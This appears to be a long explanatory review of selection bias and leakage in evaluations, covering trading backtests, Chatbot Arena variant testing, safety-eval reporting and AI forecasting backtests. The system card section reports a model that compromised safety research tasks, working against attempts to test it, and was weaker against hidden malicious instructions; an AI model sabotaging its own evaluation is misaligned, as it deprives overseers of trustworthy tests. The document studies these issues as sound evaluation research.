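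Gencay applied the correction to a search in which GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading large US stocks. The software logged every strategy it tested on data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. But with 102 logged trials, the threshold was 1.21 and the deflated ratio was 0.86. On data from 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it gained 4.7% while holding the stocks gained 40.8%.

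The correction cannot detect when a backtest uses future data. Gencay deliberately built a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a perfect deflated ratio of 1.00. The correction also needs the true number of tries, which only the researcher knows. A researcher who tries 1,000 strategies and reports only 10 will pass. Gencay's software avoids this by logging each test automatically. The only other way to justify the low threshold is to name one strategy in advance and test only that.

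A strategy that fails the correction isn't necessarily worthless. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data before anyone can distinguish it from luck at the usual standard, even if it was the only strategy tested.

### What happened to strategies after their backtests

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later performance. The backtested Sharpe ratio hardly predicted later performance, accounting for less than 2.5% of the variation (R² < 0.025).

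On its own, this is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. Over six months, luck moves an annualized Sharpe ratio by about 1.4 in either direction. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even someone who knew every true ratio would have reached an R² of only about 0.11. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms whose developers had run more backtests. This is stronger evidence, because overfitting would produce that pattern. Some features of the backtests, such as volatility, did help predict later performance. A machine-learning model that combined many of them reached an R² of 0.17 on algorithms it had not been trained on.

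The winner of Quantopian's first contest explained in a discussion of the paper that he had chosen his stocks by searching the web for lists of the best performers over the period the contest's backtest would cover. His algorithm did very well in the contest's month of new data and then did very badly. He was open about the method and thought the rules at the time strongly encouraged it.

Professionals' strategies also tend to do worse live than in backtests. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied 215 fixed-formula strategies that investment banks had developed and sold to clients. They chose these from a database of about 3,000, keeping those with enough data, on average 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years live. The abstract, reprinted in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, gives a median fall of 73% in the Sharpe ratio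 once the strategies went live. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives a median ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 of the 215 did at least as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had a negative live ratio.

The 2008 financial crisis does not seem to explain this fall. *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62% when the researchers compared only the three years before launch with the three years after. The most complex strategies also lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. This too suggests overfitting, because more rules and settings mean more versions to try.

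LeCompte notes that the fall in performance may reflect overfitting, but that other traders may also have found the same patterns and competed the profits away. We can't separate the two effects from the figures alone. Either way, most buyers of these products would have been disappointed even if they had followed the common practice of halving the backtested Sharpe ratio.

### Paper trading and the mailing swindle

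Paper trading, which means recording imaginary trades at current prices, is a much better test than a backtest because nobody can fit a strategy to prices that don't exist yet. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 32 AI methods for trading cryptocurrencies in a backtest on 2025 data, then paper traded the best of each type from June to September 2026. The two best in the backtest, both machine-learning methods that predict returns from past prices, gained 72% and 63%. In paper trading they lost 9% and 33%, while Bitcoin rose 30%.

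The researchers also ran backtests over the same months of 2026, and for the machine-learning methods the results were close to the paper-trading results (one of the two lost 35% in the backtest and 33% in paper trading). So most of the drop in performance came from the new data and little from the change of trading venue. One method kept most of its gains, and a language model, Qwen, went from losing 69% in the backtest to gaining 38% in paper trading, which suggests that a few months of results, good or bad, are weak evidence.

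Paper trading still overstates a strategy's returns, because it usually assumes that every order fills at the displayed price. Suppose a stock is listed at $10.00, but only 100 shares are for sale at that price and the next 900 cost $10.10. A paper account buys 1,000 shares at $10.00. A real buyer pays $10.09 on average, which is 0.9% more, and may lose a similar amount when selling. A strategy that earns 0.5% per trade on paper would therefore lose money.

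How much this matters depends on the simulator. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a system of language models that ran for 102 trading days in a brokerage's paper account. The prices, timing and rejected orders were real, but the effect of its orders on the market was not. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) disclose a more generous set-up in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Their paper accounts, which traded a type of futures contract with borrowed money, got the current price on every order and paid none of the exchange's regular holding charges. The simulator also closed out failing positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have.

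The other weakness is that a trader can drop a losing paper account and start again. The table above applies here too. Someone who runs ten worthless strategies in ten paper accounts for a year can expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57, even though every trade was placed before the price move it bet on. Real money makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Bailey and colleagues point out that large mutual fund groups typically close funds that do badly and replace them. The motive may be innocent, but the surviving funds have better records than the group's managers achieved across all their funds.

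*Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* describes a version of an old swindle that is an extreme case of this. A financial adviser writes to 10,240 people, telling half that a certain stock will rise in the next month and half that it will fall. A month later, the adviser writes only to the 5,120 people who got the correct prediction, again telling half "up" and half "down". After ten rounds, the ten people left have each received ten correct predictions in a row.

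Each of those ten people can check that the predictions were clear, came before the event and were right, but they can't see the other 10,230 people. The adviser has sent 20,460 letters in all, and exactly half of the predictions in them were wrong. Bailey and colleagues suggest that investors ask for a run of successes so long that faking it would cost more than it would bring in. Each extra round doubles the number of people the adviser must start with, so a run of twenty requires over a million for each person left at the end. This is much less of an obstacle by email than it was when every letter needed a stamp.

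A perfect record can also arise without a swindler. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, and that person may sincerely believe they have a gift.

### Trading agents built on language models

A language-model trading agent gives prices and news to the model, asks it what to buy and sell, and sends the orders to a broker or a simulator. Backtests of these agents have an extra problem, because the model's training data may include information about the test period. A later section covers this form of temporal leakage.

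*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, a model whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded a technology-heavy set of large US stocks in two half-year periods, one before that cutoff, in 2021, and one after it, in late 2024. The researchers chose these periods because the market rose by almost the same amount in each (13.8% and 13.4%). In the later period, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

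Li and colleagues conclude that the agents had been recalling market history they had memorized. Separate memory tests support this, since GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered more than 85% of questions about past prices and market moves. But the fall in returns doesn't prove it, because market conditions also change between the earlier and later periods, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*. Matching the market's overall return controls for only part of that change, and five agents trading through the same two periods are far from five independent experiments. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, notes that this kind of leakage has been modest in some other work on forecasting returns from news.

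Ordinary overfitting could also explain part of the fall. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of these agents and found that none applied the deflated Sharpe ratio or any similar correction. FinMem, one of the five agents in *Profit Mirage*, had a setting for how much risk it took, and its developers chose the value that earned the most in the test period. Their repeated trials and significance test don't correct for that choice.

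Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times through three periods of the US stock market: a rise, a slow fall and a crash. No run earned significantly more than its exposure to the market and to a few well-known investment styles would explain. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a developer could easily move a mediocre model up the ranking by running it several times and publishing the best run.

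*When Agents Trade* (2025), however, tested agents in live markets and found that they often beat buying and holding. Live testing rules out leakage, but it can't be repeated under the same market conditions, and no model or agent in the test was consistently best across all the assets.

Larger records are less encouraging. Barton and colleagues describe 3,505 accounts in which users gave agents real cryptocurrency to trade for 21 days. Only 16% ended in profit, and the median account lost about half its value, though a 2.3% fee on every trade made profit difficult. Their later group of agents, which traded mostly in the generous paper accounts, lost money even before fees.

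### How far the comparison with AI claims goes

The expected-maximum formula also applies outside finance. AI developers do the same thing as the strategy developer when they try many prompts on one benchmark and report the best score, or enter many versions of a model on a public leaderboard. Gencay argues that any AI system that searches for solutions and reports its best result needs the same correction. For a coding agent, this would mean a final test on tasks it cannot access, with the result judged against the number of attempts it had scored on the visible tasks.

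Luck usually affects AI tests less, however. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model that would get 70% right in the long run has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The luckiest of 45 independent versions would score about 3 points too high on average, and versions that all answer the same questions would gain less from luck. Luck can therefore decide which of two close models ranks higher, but it can't turn 30% into 80%. In trading, skill is so small relative to the noise that a lucky search can produce the entire result. New market data also takes years to arrive, whereas a tester who doubts a benchmark score can often write new questions within weeks.

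The comparison also fails because markets react to a known strategy. If traders learn that a stock tends to rise on the last day of the month, they will buy it a day earlier, and the pattern will disappear. A strategy can therefore fail after launch even though its backtest was honest and the pattern was real. A mathematics problem does not get harder because a model has solved others like it. When a model does worse on new questions than on old ones, testers still have to check whether the new ones are harder, but they can rule out this kind of reaction.

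Safety tests are an exception. If a red team reports that a model's safeguards held, people who want to misuse the model will look for methods the team didn't try. The result can then go out of date, as a trading strategy can, even if the original test was done correctly.

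## How do AI developers and testers choose which results to publish?

The best-documented case of AI developers testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score is from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site opened in 2023, and its operator has been called LMSYS, LMArena and Arena at different times.

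### The 27 variants before Llama 4

The Arena can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method that gives each AI model a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. If models A and B have scores a and b, then

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^(−(a−b)/400))

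A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

A leaderboard based on votes works only if the votes behind each published score are an unbiased sample of the model's performance. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing broke this condition. Some developers entered several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and released the one that scored best, and the other scores were never published.

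Singh and colleagues assembled data on about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Their evidence of private testing comes from a much smaller set of about 5,800 comparisons they scraped from the site in early 2025. In these they found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from university laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes with these developers and has its own models on the Arena.

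They could not see how Meta's variants scored, so nobody outside knows how much Meta gained. But we can estimate how much luck alone would add. Suppose all 27 variants were equally good, and luck affected each one's score independently. By the expected-maximum formula from the last section, the top scorer would land about two standard errors above its true level. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3000, or 0.9 percentage points, which is about 6 points of Arena score. The luckiest of the 27 would therefore gain about 13 points. A gain that small is equivalent to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%, but it can move a model up several places where many models have similar scores.

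Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so one would expect a 17-point gap from luck. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. This 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred one version, although the researchers describe the two scores as the extremes of those they saw.

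LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error and so had not really scored differently. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who may publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from chance.

### How large was the advantage?

Estimates of how much testing several variants raises the best score range from about 10 points to 100. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points on average, but their summary of the same findings gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. LMArena replied that the 100-point figure came from drawing numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own simulation, based on real votes, found a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.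 The calculation above gives 14 points for 50 variants, so LMArena's figure is a believable estimate of the gain from luck. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses the same formula with a larger estimate of the noise, and its figures imply a gain of about 46 points under human voting.

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical memo, separates two reasons why the best of many variants scores well. One is luck, which disappears as new votes come in. The other is that voters really do prefer that variant, and LMArena considers finding such a variant part of a benchmark's job.

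The trouble with this defence is that the version voters liked may not be the one people get. Meta had tuned the Llama 4 version that reached second place to appeal to voters. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta labelled it as experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release, which lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said of the Llama 4 benchmarks that "results were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different tests, The Decoder reported. Each score could have been accurate for the model tested, even though no single model had achieved them all.

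Testing private variants also gives a developer more of the visitors' prompts, which it can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in part of a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might be smaller with human voters.

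### What the Arena changed

LMArena denied that the practice was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that the rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules allowed only publicly available models on the leaderboard (LMSYS, 2024). This is sensible, because people use the ranking to choose a model, but it also guarantees that losing variants stay hidden. Singh and colleagues say they learned of private testing only in talks with the organisers, after asking why one of Cohere's models was getting so few votes.

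The operator has since addressed the role of luck in published scores, but not the scores that go unpublished. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 it began marking a score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. If the old votes remain in the average, an equal number of new ones will halve the error from selection. But the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant partway through. Singh and colleagues had asked the operator to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time, but the policy does neither. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside over 400 public models evaluated.

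A newer rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. Developers who want a leaderboard score before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release, and the Arena removes the score if it finds a difference.

### Leaderboards without votes

Hidden variants gain less from luck on a fixed benchmark, where they all answer the same questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. This reduction is probably smaller on the Arena, where different visitors vote on each variant. Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to distinguish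 from luck even if no variants had been hidden.

The top score on a leaderboard is usually a little too high, because among models with similar ability, the one that happened to get favourable questions will come first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the leader's score on each of 14 benchmarks should come down by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. The correction was 0.90 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

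Testers also have to choose how to score unusual answers, and this choice can affect the result more than luck does. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refuses some questions on dangerous subjects and can pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted the older model's answers towards its score, but dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Someone choosing a model for everyday work might prefer to count the older model's answers, while someone comparing what the two models can do might prefer separate scores. Either method is defensible as long as testers publish the scoring rule with the score.

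### Safety tests, where a low score is convenient

Developers want high scores on leaderboards, but a low score is more convenient when the test is whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, because a high one may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. Weak testing can therefore suit the developer, since it makes a dangerous ability look absent.

Testers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can, with suitable tools, instructions and numbers of attempts. The number of attempts alone can decide the result. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will usually fail if it gets one try but has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and a real user who can recognise a good answer will keep trying.

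*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples of how much the testing method can change a score. Google DeepMind scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the result on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests didn't support it. He also says that he cherry-picked these cases because companies publish too little for a systematic study, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

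Poor elicitation can be an honest mistake. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* notes that asking models to reason in steps usually improves their answers, but often made Google's PaLM perform worse. A tester who used this standard technique would have underestimated PaLM.

Stein-Perlman mainly complains that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and concluded that particular models were not too dangerous, but mostly did not explain how the results supported those conclusions. For example, OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed it below the threshold for high risk, and did not say what result would have put it above. In its report on an earlier model, Anthropic had described one of its biology tests as too easy to rule out danger. It used the test again in its report on Claude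 4 but didn't repeat the warning.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked omissions more systematically by comparing the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what a report on chemical and biological tests should contain. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. For instance, all three reports lacked full details of elicitation, and none stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The 16 criteria were spread across the reports, and Gemini's report at least partly met 5 of the 19 that applied to its best-documented test. The researchers sent their assessments to the three companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

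Two of their examples show how a missing detail can change the meaning of a result. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. So the newer model had improved, and the easier format had hidden it. SecureBio only published its recommendation to use the harder version after OpenAI's report came out, so this was hardly a trick. In the second example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts from other sources, and Gemini turned out to be ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the rest. (On one of the six, the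 humans had taken a harder version.)

These reports were among the most detailed that any company published in spring 2025. A checklist of this kind also measures disclosure rather than the quality of testing, so a company could run a weak test, describe it fully and score well. That would still be an improvement, because readers could see that the test was weak.

### A reassuring headline

A system card can include an unwelcome result and still give most readers the wrong impression. In 2026 the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Simula summarises its findings in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

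The card reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test it. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input. Simula's researchers say Anthropic reported these declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and call this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence showed. Anthropic's launch announcement described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

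Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's summary came from a broad automated assessment, and a model can get much worse on one test without changing the overall result much. A sevenfold rise is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would matter much less than one from 10% to 70%. But a reader who saw only the announcement would not know there was another result to look up.

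Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because Anthropic had used internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that it doesn't offer to customers. Simula found similar problems in the cards from OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its model compares with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

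Simula also criticised a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. Anthropic had mentioned this in the card, and after a public outcry it told *WIRED* that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised and said, in a statement that Willison quotes, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic then revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which switches to an Opus model. Anthropic was responding to the outcry, not to Simula, and did not address how it had reported the declines in safety. Still, the episode shows that a disclosure deep in a long document can have consequences once somebody finds it.

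### What "we found nothing" is worth

An outside red team that breaks a model's safeguards can show the developer how it did so, and the developer can check, but a team that finds nothing can only describe how hard it looked.

Suppose that each attempt to break a safeguard has the same small chance of success. If 300 independent attempts all fail, that chance could still be as high as 1%, because 300 attempts with a 1% chance of success would all fail about 5% of the time. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the team has a 74% chance of finding nothing, but 10,000 similar attempts by the public after the model goes on sale would almost certainly succeed at least once. This calculation understates the risk, because attackers will also look for methods that the team didn't try.

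The statement "we found no serious failures" can come from two people with an afternoon or from twenty people with three months and access to the model's internals, and readers often can't tell which. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered various topics. The average was 1.25 for what the testers had examined, but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for who selected and paid them. The paper proposes that every evaluation come with an audit card, a short structured statement of these facts. *Evaluation Cards* describes a related system that collects details of benchmark results in one format. It applied the system to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and also found systematic gaps in reporting.

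A red-teamer who reports no problems also risks little. If somebody breaks the model a month later, the red-teamer can say, often truthfully, that the attacker used a new method or that the developer had changed the model since the test. The red-teamer might lose the next contract over such a failure, but might lose it sooner over a critical report. Even a tester who charges no fee can depend on developers' cooperation for some of its work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, takes no payment for its risk assessments, but according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and free use of them.

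A developer that offers a bounty for finding failures pays only for those it can reproduce, so a person who searches carelessly and reports nothing earns nothing. But an unclaimed bounty may just mean that few people tried. If a skilled person must work for a week for a 1% chance at $10,000, the expected reward is only $100, so most will do something else. Bounty hunters also don't report their failed attempts. One reproducible failure proves that a failure is possible, but readers can't tell whether it happens once in ten tries or once in a million unless they know the number of attempts.

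The developer can then choose which testers to quote. Suppose it hires five teams that work independently, each with a 60% chance of finding a serious problem. There is a 92% chance that at least one team finds nothing. Quoting only that team's report is selective in the same way as publishing only the best of 27 variants, even though every word of the report may be true.

### What testers have good reason to withhold

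Some omissions protect the public. A full account of how a red team got past a model's safeguards would help attackers do the same, and a test of weapons knowledge may itself contain dangerous information. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which will then score well from memory.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) accepts all three reasons. It recommends "selective disclosure", meaning that evaluators withhold dangerous details, not unflattering results. Developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it, and governments or other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls, while the public gets a general description of the test and how the evaluator built it. Otherwise, the institute says, evaluators should publish as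 much as possible, including their methods, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest.

A developer can therefore keep its test questions secret and still publish the number of runs, the hours the testers worked, the version they tested and whether its safeguards were on. An attacker couldn't learn what to type from any of these details. A statement such as "The team succeeded within ten minutes" is a borderline case, because it would encourage attackers even with no method attached. A developer might reasonably wait to publish it until it had fixed the problem. Reed and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for private tests, in which the developer publishes one example question, with parts blacked out if necessary. They also counted a criterion as met when a company withheld details for security reasons but a third party had vouched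 for the missing information.

The safest facts for a developer to publish are those about how results were selected. It can say how many variants it tested, how many outside teams it hired, how many of their reports it is quoting, and whether the testers or the company decided what to leave out. Readers still have to trust the company's count unless someone else kept one or the company committed to its list of tests in advance, for example through the sealed commitments described in a later section.

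## Can an AI forecaster be judged on questions whose answers are already known?

Only roughly, because it is hard to be sure that the forecaster didn't already have the answers.

A cleaner test is to ask about future events and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. But a developer who changes a prompt today might wait months to learn whether the change helped, and by then a newer model may be available. Most developers therefore backtest, as traders do. They choose a past date, ask the system about events between that date and today, and get a score within hours.

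Testing an AI forecaster on questions whose answers are already known risks overfitting, a problem traders also face. It also risks temporal leakage, in which information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the forecaster. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that leakage can happen through search results, the choice of questions or the model's training data. A model can also copy forecasts that people made at the time, which makes comparing it with those people circular.

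### Search results from the future

Most AI forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a backtest, developers usually set the search engine's date filter to the day the question opened and assume this keeps out later information.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested whether date filters keep out later information, using 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They collected about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter and had a language model judge whether each page contained information from after the cutoff date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. About a third of all the pages contained some information from after the cutoff.

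One of the questions, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile-launch database that first appeared in 2017 but that its owners had updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on each page doesn't reliably exclude later information, because some of those dates are wrong. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it omits. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and includes no war shows that there was none by 2024.

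El Lahib and colleagues tested how these pages affect scores by giving them to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and asking it 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.24, the same as with no pages and barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With the pages that leaked most, its score was 0.108 (0.10 in the abstract). They chose these questions because at least one page gave away the answer to each, so the effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller. If 41% of questions improved by this much and the rest not at all, the average score would still fall by about 0.05.

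Developers can try to delete pages that leak the answer, but this distorts the backtest in another way. Suppose an article pointed to the wrong outcome in March and its author corrected it in June. A forecaster in March would have read the misleading version, but the filter removes the article from the backtest, so the system looks more accurate than it would have been in March.

The order of search results can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. This can happen even when every page is authentic, because today's search engine ranks old pages partly by what turned out to matter.

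### Questions that give themselves away

Suppose a developer ran a backtest in 2025 using a question that someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by the time of the test. A forecaster who knew the test's date could therefore have answered "no" without knowing anything else about her.

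Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, found the same flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues (2024) and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues (2025). A typical question is whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. If it has already resolved, the war must have happened. Even a small share of such questions can matter, because the differences between good forecasters are also small. If a system would otherwise have a Brier score of 0.2 on each of 10% of the questions, using the flaw to answer them perfectly would improve its average score by 0.02.

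Other developers have a language model write the questions afterwards from news reports. Journalists report what happened much more often than what didn't, and some of the resulting questions are ones nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. One dataset asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset's questions are of this kind, though they call the estimate subjective. More tellingly, even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly. This method also leaves some questions out. If a company closes in early 2025, it drops out of the news, so the model writes no question about its revenue later that year. Forecasters in 2024 might well have got that question wrong.

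Testers can fix the Queen Elizabeth problem by keeping only questions they could already have resolved, whether the answer was yes or no. That rules out most questions with distant deadlines, so the backtest provides little evidence about long-range forecasting.

Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that these flaws inflated any published result. If the flaws help every AI system equally, a backtest can still rank the systems correctly. But it could overstate their skill relative to human forecasters who made their predictions before the outcome was known.

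### Frozen archives

Instead of searching the live web, a developer can search copies of pages saved before a question resolved. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, stores pages this way. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the company's system ranks pages with Google but shows the forecaster only the stored versions. That prevents leaks through updated pages, but Google's ranking may still reflect later events.

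Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) also avoid Google in *HINDCAST*. Their system, Hindcast, instead searches about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026 and returns only those written before the forecast date. They tested nine open models, most of them small, on 216 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket. Each model answered the questions once from memory and once with the search tool.

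The archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. It improved forecasts about sports and awards, which Reddit users discuss in detail beforehand, but worsened forecasts about entertainment. Nearly all the entertainment questions asked whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always no. The models mostly predicted no without the archive, but with it they mistook fans' excitement for evidence that the song would reach number one.

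Hindcast's dates are strict, but its choice of questions leaks information about the outcomes. Ye and colleagues wanted events that Reddit had discussed, so they had a language model rate how strongly earlier posts supported the outcome that later occurred, and kept only markets with strong evidence. This would tend to exclude questions on which Reddit was confidently wrong, so searching Reddit probably helps less on questions that weren't selected this way.

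An archive also needs constant updating. Hindcast's archive ends in January 2026, and for most of its questions the models had to forecast from that point, typically about three weeks before the market closed. For events in late 2026, its newest posts would be almost a year old. An archive also can't remove what a model learned in training, so Hindcast relies on models older than the questions.

### What the model remembers

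Developers usually try to keep a model from answering from memory by testing it only on events after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data supposedly contains nothing. They publish these dates to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, and the dates aren't exact. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 said it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave the meeting's date as November 15. It could have guessed, though, since in October the press had discussed a possible visit. A model's instructions can also reveal later events. Anthropic's chat service reportedly told Claude, whose training data ended in November 2024, that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

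The safest choice is to use only questions that resolve after a model's release, because the model cannot have trained on later events. But when a model is new, none of these questions have resolved, so the developer has to wait to score it.

A common check for leakage, like the one Li and colleagues ran on trading agents, is whether a model does much better before its training cutoff than after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can't distinguish memorized answers from legitimate knowledge.

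They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Then they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale relative to the crowd forecast. A tester using the usual check would have concluded that answers had leaked to all four.

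The likely explanation is that a model knows most about the world just before its cutoff, and this helps more with an event two months later than with one a year later. Zhang and Stadie call this legitimate advantage recency. The trouble for the tester is that

measured error = honest error − leakage

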